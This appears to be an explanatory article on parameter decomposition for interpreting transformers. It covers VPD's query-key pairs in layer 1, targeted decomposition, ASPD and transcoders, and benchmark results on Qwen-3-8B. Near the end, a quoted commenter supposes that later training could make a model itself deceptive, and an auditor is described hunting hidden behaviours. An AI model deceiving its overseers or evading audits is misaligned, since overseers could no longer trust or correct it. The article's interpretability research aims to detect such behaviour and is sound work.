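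Suppose two query subcomponents have readings of 2 and 1, and two key subcomponents have readings of 3 and -1. If the first query subcomponent has couplings of 0.5 and 0 with the two key subcomponents, and the second has couplings of 0.2 and 1, the four pairs contribute 3, 0, 0.6 and -1. The score is their sum, 2.6.

A subcomponent that spans several heads needs only a small addition. The model's query matrix stacks six blocks of 128 rows, one for each head, and the key matrix does the same. The writing vector of a subcomponent therefore consists of six blocks too, $u_c=(u_c^0,\dots,u_c^5)$, while its reading direction $v_c$ is the same for all heads. One pair contributes six numbers, one to each head's score:

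$$(v_c\cdot a_t)\,(v_{c'}\cdot a_{t'})\,\big(k^0_\tau,\dots,k^5_\tau\big),\qquad k^h_\tau=(u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\,u_{c'}^h.$$

If the pair's readings are 2 and 3 and its couplings in the first three heads are 0.5, 0.1 and -0.2, it adds 3 to the score in the first head, adds 0.6 in the second and subtracts 1.2 in the third. The pair responds to the same two properties of the text in every head but can affect each head's attention differently.

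The algebra works for any way of writing the two matrices as sums, including singular value decomposition, so the pairs are only as meaningful as the subcomponents in them. The sum is exact only if it includes the leftover Δ-components. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the same product of query and key matrices into interpretable subspaces, but for one head at a time.

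We can split an attention score exactly into contributions from each pair, but we can't split the attention weights this way, because the contributions add up only before the softmax. A pair that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect on the weights, however large the amount, while a pair that adds 2 to just one position's score makes that position's weight 7.4 times larger relative to the others.

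### Two measures of interaction

Bushnaq and colleagues define one measure that depends almost entirely on the weights and another that depends on the text. The first, the static interaction strength, starts from the coupling and corrects for two arbitrary choices. Doubling $u_c$ and halving $v_c$ leaves a subcomponent unchanged but doubles its couplings, so the measure multiplies each $u$ by the length of its $v$. Reversing the signs of both vectors also changes nothing except the sign of the couplings. The measure therefore includes a sign $\sigma_c$, which is the sign of the subcomponent's average reading on tokens where it is causally important:

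$$\text{static}(c,c',\tau,h)=\big(\sigma_c\,\|v_c\|\,u_c^h\big)^\top R_\tau\,\big(\sigma_{c'}\,\|v_{c'}\|\,u_{c'}^h\big)$$

A positive value means the pair usually raises the score at that distance. Only the sign of the measure depends on data.

To compare heads, they subtract each head's mean over all pairs and distances and divide by its standard deviation. They justify this by saying that each head has its own softmax, which makes differences in average and scale irrelevant. That isn't quite right for scale, because scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 10 and 0 give nearly all the attention to the first position. The standardised values therefore show which pairs stand out within a head, but not how concentrated its attention is.

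The second measure, the data-dependent interaction strength, is a pair's actual contribution to the score for two positions in a text, in other words one term of the sum. Its relation to the first measure is simple:

$$\text{data-dependent}=\text{static}\times\frac{\sigma_c\,(v_c\cdot a_t)}{\|v_c\|}\times\frac{\sigma_{c'}\,(v_{c'}\cdot a_{t'})}{\|v_{c'}\|}$$

Here the static strength is the value before standardisation. The two fractions measure how far the activations at each position extend along the subcomponents' reading directions, with the reading's usual sign counted as positive.

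The measures diverge when the text doesn't produce the readings that the weights suit. With a static strength of 2 and readings of 3 and 4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to the score. If the second reading is 0 because the key's usual tokens are absent, the pair adds nothing, and if it is -1, the pair lowers the score by 6. A pair with a modest static strength can also dominate a score if both readings are very large.

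### Three behaviours in layer 1

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the measures to layer 1, which has 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use. Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head.

The three behaviours they studied involve two query subcomponents (316 and 308) and four key subcomponents (329, 119, 218 and 485). This table shows how the six heads take part:

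| Head | Previous token (316 with 329) | Syntax boundary (316 with 119) | "It is", "there is" (308 with 218 or 485) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least weakly | a few tokens back | hardly at all |
| 1 | most strongly | the boundary token itself | hardly at all |
| 2 | at least weakly | mildly, very close by | hardly at all |
| 3 | at least weakly | fewer kinds of token, mostly close by | most strongly |
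| 4 | not clearly | many tokens back | hardly at all |
| 5 | at least weakly | a few tokens back | weakly |

### Attending to the previous token

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and are causally important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of token positions, respectively. Their static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in head 1 and several others. Because both are nearly always active, they make these heads favour recent tokens almost regardless of their content.

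To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent they tried made no distinguishable difference.

This shows that attention to recent tokens depends on 316, but the comparison with the others is uneven, because removing a subcomponent that affects attention at only 2 percent of positions can't change an average over all positions by more than 0.02, even if it completely controls attention where it is active. Removing 316 also removes its pairs with all 48 key subcomponents, so the test doesn't isolate the role of key 329. In a second test, the researchers subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores on example texts, and attention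 to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had given them moderate or strong attention.

If several heads attend to the same token, they could be copying the same information several times or different parts of it. The value and output matrices determine this. For each head they combine into one matrix, $W_{OV}^h=W_O^hW_V^h$, which reads from and writes to at most 128 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. To compare what two heads read, the researchers compute $M=(W_{OV}^h)^\top W_{OV}^h$ for each head and take the cosine similarity between the results, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

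$$S(M_a,M_b)=\frac{\langle M_a,M_b\rangle}{\|M_a\|\,\|M_b\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two heads read from the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 if their directions don't overlap at all. To compare what the heads write, the researchers use $W_{OV}^h(W_{OV}^h)^\top$ instead. Two random heads of this size would score about $128/(768+128+1)\approx0.14$. Because activations vary much more along some directions than others, the researchers also weight the directions by that variation and recompute the random baseline by simulation.

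The heads were about as similar as random ones, slightly less so in what they read and slightly more so in what they write. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information. That would help explain why the model uses several heads, since one head can pass on at most 128 numbers from the previous token, while five can pass on up to 640. The measure can't show what the information is. Key 329 is active almost everywhere, so no particular group of value subcomponents goes with it.

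### Moving information from the last syntax boundary

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". Key 119 is causally important at 16 percent of positions. Its static interaction with query 316 is strongest at longer distances, though the relevant distance varies by head. Query 316 is almost always active, so the pair's effect depends on whether a token that activates key 119 occurred far enough back.

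For each text, Bushnaq and colleagues used data-dependent strengths to calculate the attention pattern that this pair would produce alone, then compared it with the real one. In most heads, the pair contributes substantially to attention on earlier full stops, commas and newlines. They report no ablation of key 119, and removing query 316 would also disrupt the previous-token behaviour.

We know more about what this pair moves. The researchers listed 17 value subcomponents that clearly tend to be important at the same tokens as key 119. Several have labels about punctuation or formatting. For example, 984 responds to punctuation and symbols, 531 to opening brackets and quotation marks, and 494 to positions where a line break or indentation is likely to follow.

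They also listed the five value and five output subcomponents most aligned with each head on these tokens. Value subcomponent 984 appears in the lists for all six heads. The output subcomponents differ more between heads, and none of head 1's five appears in another head's list. The output subcomponent most aligned with head 4, which attends furthest back, responds to closing brackets in code and mathematics. These lists seem to conflict with the similarity measure, which indicates that the heads read from rather different directions and write to slightly more similar ones than chance would predict. The conflict may not be real, because the alignment score grows with a subcomponent's size, so a large subcomponent can rank high for every head.

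Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses this information to close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations, but they didn't trace it downstream in this analysis. Their bracket example gives the idea some support, since the model's prediction there depended on layer 1 attention.

### Recognising "it is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "seems", "remains" and forms of "to be", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "he was excited", for instance, it responds to "was", but the model normally doesn't need it.

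The pair formula explains the difference. A query subcomponent can affect attention only if some earlier token gives a strong reading on a matching key subcomponent. Query 308 has its strongest distance-dependent interactions with key 218, which responds to "it", and key 485, which responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". After "he", neither key has a strong reading, so the data-dependent strength is close to zero despite the high static strength, and masking the query changes little.

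The pair of 308 and 218 detects "it" followed by a linking verb, whether "it" refers to something, as in "it is mine", or is only a grammatical placeholder, as in "it is unusual". The detection is crude, as a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Key 485 overlaps with 218 but misses the "it" in "make it probable", which 218 detects.

When either key is important, the same four value subcomponents (744, 180, 946 and 649) are the most likely to be important too. A fifth, 448, is associated only with key 485. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the information these value subcomponents carry as partly grammatical and partly about content, but didn't work out what the output matrix does with it.

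This behaviour is the weakest example of a computation spread over heads. Query 308 has most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere, so someone studying head 3 alone might well have found it. This example also has the least causal evidence. Ablating single query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect except for 316, but averaging over all tokens would probably hide the effect of such a specialised detector. A better test would remove 308 only at linking verbs, then check whether attention to "it" falls in heads 3 and 5 and whether the predicted next words change.

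### Four pairs out of 720

Layer 1 has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs, and the three behaviours involve four of these. The behaviours cover more of the layer than this count suggests, because most of the layer's attention scores seem to involve query 316 or key 329. But these two subcomponents are also the least informative, because it's hard to infer the purpose of a part that is active almost everywhere. Either one may also combine several circuits that VPD couldn't separate.

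Bushnaq and colleagues say they have explored very little of attention, even in this small model. They analysed only one of its four layers, and they suspect that layer's decomposition is somewhat pathological. They also haven't studied how attention subcomponents interact across layers, as happens in the two-step induction circuit.

It is also unclear how much of the spread over heads comes from the model and how much from the method. VPD treats the six heads' query weights as one matrix, and the importance loss is lower for one subcomponent that spans six heads than for six separate ones. We would expect even a random writing vector to have some weight in every head. Because a mask scales the whole subcomponent, training never tests whether its part in head 2 matters when its part in head 1 remains. Researchers could test each head's part separately by deleting one block $u_c^h$ at a time.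 If deleting the blocks of subcomponent 316 in heads 0, 2, 3 and 5 made the model's predictions worse, those heads would be contributing to the predictions.

To test whether the account holds for all 24 heads, one could rebuild each head's scores on new text from its strongest pairs and count how many are needed to match the original attention and the model's predictions. If a few dozen pairs per layer were enough, it would be feasible to catalogue attention by listing them. If hundreds of small contributions were needed, the formula would still be correct, but the list would explain much less.

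It would also be useful to look for the same pairs in decompositions with other random seeds. It would be better to compare reading directions and couplings, because the writing directions of matching queries and keys can drift together. A pair that reappears with the same reading directions and the same dependence on distance is more likely to reflect how the model's attention works.

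## Can the method be made cheap enough for larger models?

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They had decomposed a model with 67 million parameters. Two months later one of them, Lee Sharkey, sounded more cautious in a paper with Antoine Vigouroux. The two write that decomposing a large model is costly and risky because it takes vast amounts of computation, and that the largest current models are still several orders of magnitude away.

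### Where the computation goes

Each training step runs the target model once, then does a forward and a backward pass through the importance function. It also does one more of each through the masked model for every reconstruction loss and every update by the adversary. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

The masked model is also slower than the target. In a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $C$ subcomponents take $C(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ multiplications per token, while the original matrix takes $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the two are equal at 384 subcomponents. VPD started with about 1,600 per matrix on average, which for a matrix of this size takes roughly four times as many multiplications as the original.

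The importance function may require even more computation. It is eight times as large as the whole language model, and VPD trained it on a quarter as many tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Nobody knows whether the importance function has to stay 19 times as large as the weights it helps to decompose, but if it does, a model with 8 billion parameters would need one with well over 100 billion.

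VPD needs so much data because the importances must be accurate on everything the model does. It needs so many passes because it evaluates each set of masks by the model's final output, so the signal must pass through every later layer. Researchers have tried to reduce both by explaining only part of the data or by checking each matrix locally.

### Two sentences about athletes

The most extreme way to save data is in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Christensen and Riggs Smith decomposed GPT-2-small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", whose last words the model predicts correctly. (Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a decomposition of a single layer, but the losses it used only make sense with several.)

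With so little data, the decomposition often took the shortcut described earlier and wrote the answer in the last layer. Suppose GPT-2's early layers give "golf" a score of 5 and the last layer adds nothing. A decomposition using this shortcut could mark the early layers as unimportant and put a subcomponent that writes +5 into the last layer, along with others that write a total of -5 so that the weights still sum correctly. If it marks only the +5 subcomponent as important and the masks equal the importances, the score is still 5. Random masks on all layers at once give only a noisy sign of the problem, because the score still averages 5.

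The partial reconstruction losses that Christensen and Riggs Smith added catch this by masking only a random subset $M$ of the layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}}=D\big(f(x\mid W'^{\,l}\text{ for } l\in M,\ W^l\text{ for } l\notin M),\,f(x\mid W)\big)$$

In the example, if only the last layer is masked, the real mechanism and the shortcut both write "golf" and the score is 10. If only the early layers are masked, neither writes it and the score is 0. Both errors raise the loss. The loss has two versions, one with random masks and one with masks equal to the importances, and each had 100 times the weight of the corresponding loss for the whole network.

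The decomposition ended with 96 active subcomponents across both sentences. The paper calls this a 99 percent reduction in size, leaving aside heads that fall back on uniform attention. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Bryant's name, "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods".

To test them, the researchers went back to the original GPT-2 and suppressed the corresponding directions:

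$$W\leftarrow W-\sum_k(\hat u_k^\top W\hat v_k)\,\hat u_k\hat v_k^\top,$$

where $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are a subcomponent's writing and reading directions, rescaled to length 1. This removes everything that $W$ carries from one direction to the other. If $W$ carries 3 units and the subcomponent accounts for 2 of them, the edit removes all 3, so it tests the directions and not the subcomponent's exact weights.

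Suppressing the "Woods" direction made the model much less likely to predict golf. For Bryant, suppressing a direction on both names had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" suggests basketball by itself while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edits had little effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 facts written by GPT-5, such as the location of the Great Wall. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

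This shows that the edits are narrow, but not that the first MLP layer stores the fact. Suppressing a direction at "Woods" might make it harder for the model to recognise the man, in which case it should also get his nationality wrong. None of the 30 facts printed in the paper is about either athlete, or about golf or basketball. Christensen and Riggs Smith warn against inferring storage from a successful edit. Causal tracing, a standard technique, suggested that the Bryant fact could be edited in any of the first six MLP layers, yet the model still got the fact right after they deleted the layer where editing worked best.

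### Adding ordinary text to the chosen data

A decomposition trained only on chosen inputs is unreliable on other inputs. Suppose we decompose the three-feature matrix using only feature 1. A subcomponent that reads along (1, 0, 0) works, but so does one that reads along (1, 7, -4), because both give a reading of 1 on the only input used in training. Subtracting the second subcomponent from the network would break the network's handling of feature 2.

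Targeted parameter decomposition, which Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced in July 2026, deals with this by training on two streams of data. The target stream contains the inputs to explain, and the other contains ordinary text from the model's training distribution. As in VPD, each matrix consists of subcomponents and a leftover. A training step works as follows:

1. On a batch of target data, an adversary sets the masks of the leftover and of the subcomponents marked unimportant. The output must survive, so the important subcomponents have to produce it by themselves.
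2. On a batch of ordinary text, the leftover stays whole and the subcomponents get random masks.
3. The importance loss applies to both batches, with double weight on ordinary text because fewer subcomponents are active there.
4. The gradients from both batches are added before the update.

The second batch rules out the reading direction (1, 7, -4). On feature 2, masking a subcomponent with that direction would change the output unless its importance were 1, which the importance loss penalizes. The total loss is lowest when the subcomponent ignores feature 2. Mechanisms that the target data never use can stay in the leftover without penalty.

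Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the compressed-computation model's 100 inputs and recovered exactly the three expected pieces of the input matrix. Five subcomponent slots per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then extracted what the four-block language model uses for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the arithmetic operations of the full decomposition:

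| | Full decomposition (VPD) | CSS only |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Subcomponents at the start | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Layers in the importance function | 8 | 2 |
| Width of the importance function | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Subcomponents found | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Active at an average position | 205 | 90 |

The average divergence from the target model was 0.45 when an adversary chose the masks. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe this as at least as accurate as the full decomposition. The comparison may favour their method if CSS is easier to reconstruct than the mixture of texts in the Pile.

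A model built from the 1,638 subcomponents alone had a divergence of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English it mostly predicted "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. For example, one was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it worsened the model's predictions only on CSS.

### Does it agree with a full decomposition?

Vigouroux and Sharkey first checked whether targeted decompositions are consistent, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds produced similar subcomponents, especially in their reading directions. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both prompts together, 69 had a close match in at least one of the separate runs: 18 only in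 the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both.

The agreement with VPD's full decomposition is much weaker, at least in the number of subcomponents: the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same two prompts, instead of 77. Most of this gap probably comes from merging. If two subcomponents always have readings of 2 and 3 on the target data, one piece that writes $2u_1+3u_2$ can replace both. The two prompts have only six token positions in total, and the first is the same in both, so each matrix receives at most five different vectors. Five rank-one pieces are therefore enough to reproduce what a matrix does on these vectors, or 120 for all 24 matrices. The count of 77 thus reflects the size of the target more than the number of mechanisms.

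Merging also affects what the pieces represent. In the superposition model with an identity matrix in the middle, when the target was one feature, the method recovered only the part of the identity that copies that feature. With three target features, it recovered the whole rank-two matrix. A researcher has to choose target data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest, which is hard without already knowing something about them.

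The merged pieces can be good enough for editing. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to a 12-block transformer with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings and found 248 subcomponents for the two import prompts. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased "np" or "pd", with a divergence below 0.01 on other text. When they decomposed the model without the stream of ordinary text, removing any subcomponent caused heavy side effects. The athlete edits may have avoided this problem because they removed only what the original matrix carried between two directions, whereas subtracting a poorly constrained subcomponent can add new errors.

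They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP matrix. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in realistic code, and its predictions on most other tokens barely changed. This is good evidence for these subcomponents, because training never rewarded swapping and they tried no other pairs. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, as the paper acknowledges.

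Reducing the compute in this way also reduces faithfulness. On ordinary text, the method never removes the leftover or tests the masks with an adversary, so the strict test covers only the target data. The leftover can also contain an undetected second mechanism that does the same job. The test for such duplicates described earlier found no sign of them for the import prompts, but it did for some of the CSS subcomponents. An undetected copy would matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to delete all of a model's knowledge of something.

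### Tying weights to activation features

The other approach keeps the full range of inputs but stops checking the model's final output. *Weights Read and Write Features* introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) in September 2026. It starts from the non-uniqueness problem raised at the beginning, that the weights alone give no reason to prefer the three-feature matrix's columns over its rows.

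Activations can narrow the choice of how to split the matrix. A sparse autoencoder trained on the matrix's inputs would probably have one latent for each feature. If each piece of the matrix may be active only when its own latent is, splitting by columns works but splitting by rows doesn't, because features 2 and 3 both depend on the second row.

Ideally, each component would affect, or respond to, only a few activation features. One could measure this by removing component $c$ and recording how much feature $i$ changes, or by removing the feature and recording how much the use of the component changes. With 36,864 of each, that would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD instead builds the link in. A single encoder produces a list of latents $s_t$ at each token, and latent $c$ both represents a feature and switches component $c$ on or off:

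$$\hat y_t=\sum_c \phi(s_{t,c})\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c,$$

where $x_t$ is the vector entering the matrix and $\phi$ is 1 if the latent is positive and 0 otherwise. The encoder keeps an average of 32 latents per token, so ASPD needs no separate sparsity penalty. Its two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}=\frac1T\sum_t\|y_t-\hat y_t\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}=\frac1T\sum_t\|r_t-d(s_t)\|^2.$$

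The first compares the components' output with the matrix's real output $y_t$. The second requires a decoder $d$ to rebuild the activations $r_t$ (the residual stream before or after the matrix) from the latents, which keeps the latents meaningful as features.

ASPD takes far less compute than VPD because the signal comes directly from the matrix's output. It needs no masks, adversary or repeated runs of the network. The researchers decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2-small together into 442,368 components, using 2 billion tokens and four GPUs.

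It is less clear that ASPD solves non-uniqueness. The components now depend on the latents, and dictionaries of latents aren't unique either, since features split as the dictionary grows. ASPD may therefore move some of the ambiguity from the weights to the activations.

### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

The same formula covers transcoders. In a transcoder without biases that imitates a single matrix, latent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$, and its switch opens when the reading is positive. A reading of 2 then contributes $2u_c$ and a reading of -1 contributes nothing, as with a ReLU. *Weights Read and Write Features* concludes that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method, and calls this version PD Transcoder. In ASPD, by contrast, a component's switch need not depend on the direction the component reads.

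This stretches the term, because neither method requires the components to sum to the weights. In the earlier example, the network has a single weight of 3, and each of the ten unrelated experts has a weight of 3. If each task has its own latent, the right expert switches on every time and both of ASPD's losses can be zero. But the experts sum to 30, and there is no leftover to record the difference. Subtracting one expert from the real weight would leave zero and break all ten tasks.

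### Results on Qwen-3-8B

The largest model in the ASPD paper is Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, but the experiment covers only one of its matrices, the attention output matrix in layer 17. Each method used 36,864 components and 2 billion tokens:

| Measure | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Overlap between components | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | |
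| Match with the affected feature | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Editing one feature, relative to random edits | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Share of the change in that feature | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.020 | |

The overlap measures how often two components respond to the same tokens, so lower is better. For the third row, a language model judged whether a component and the feature it affects most respond to similar texts. The features came from a separately trained autoencoder, so ASPD couldn't benefit from its own latents. The editing tests removed up to 50 components at a time.

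ASPD and the transcoder do about equally well on most of these measures, and ASPD's lead in the fourth row is smaller than it looks. When researchers edit one feature with either method, about 5 percent of the total change falls on that feature and the rest falls elsewhere. ASPD's ratio is higher because its random edits hit the chosen feature less often. Five percent is still far more than one feature among 36,864 would get if the change were spread evenly.

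VPD's scores are close to random, which seems to weaken the claim that it is ready for larger models. Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, raised its intruder score only to 0.26, and automatically adjusting its sparsity penalty didn't help. But the test may be unfair, because it used the same loss weights for VPD on three very different models, although those weights are known to need tuning. A single matrix in the middle of a deep network may also have so little influence on the final output that VPD has little to learn from.

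The researchers also tried adding VPD's requirements to PD Transcoder. Requiring the components to sum to the weights lowered its intruder score on Qwen-3-8B from 0.60 to 0.36, and requiring the output to survive random removals lowered it to 0.22. They left both requirements out of ASPD, although they accept that the second could make components easier to edit independently and prevent feature splitting. The scores may have fallen because components look cleaner when they don't have to account for the real weights, or because a transcoder's simple switches are poorly suited to these requirements. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, we can conclude from ASPD's scores that its components respond to recognisable texts, but not that the model's weights divide the same way.

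### Are transformers sparse enough?

Reducing the compute needed for training wouldn't help if large models don't have the structure these methods look for. The LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier doubted that transformers are sparse enough, and suspected that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. For example, a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid getting caught might be active on one token in 10,000 during the original training, but much more often if later training made the model itself deceptive. The commenter saw no clear way around this, but thought small transformers might still have sparse explanations because the world they model can probably be described sparsely.

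One of the VPD researchers conceded only that many circuits active on every token would be hard to separate. If two circuits are common but not active on every token, separating them should lower the training loss, unless the model always uses them together. This argument concerns the best solution, and the researcher didn't know whether training with the current method would find it in practice, so the commenter's question remains open.

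Rare mechanisms are also difficult because they have to appear often enough in the training data for VPD to learn them, even though its losses don't discourage them and its frequency penalty favours them. A circuit used on one token in 10,000 would come up about 1.3 million times in VPD's training data, but one used on one token in 10 million would come up about 1,300 times, or once in roughly 300 batches. Even if VPD found the rarer circuit, its average importance would be below the one-in-a-million threshold the researchers used to decide which subcomponents to count.

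Targeted decomposition could help here, because a researcher who suspects such a mechanism can fill the target stream with texts that trigger it. But an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may not know which texts to collect.
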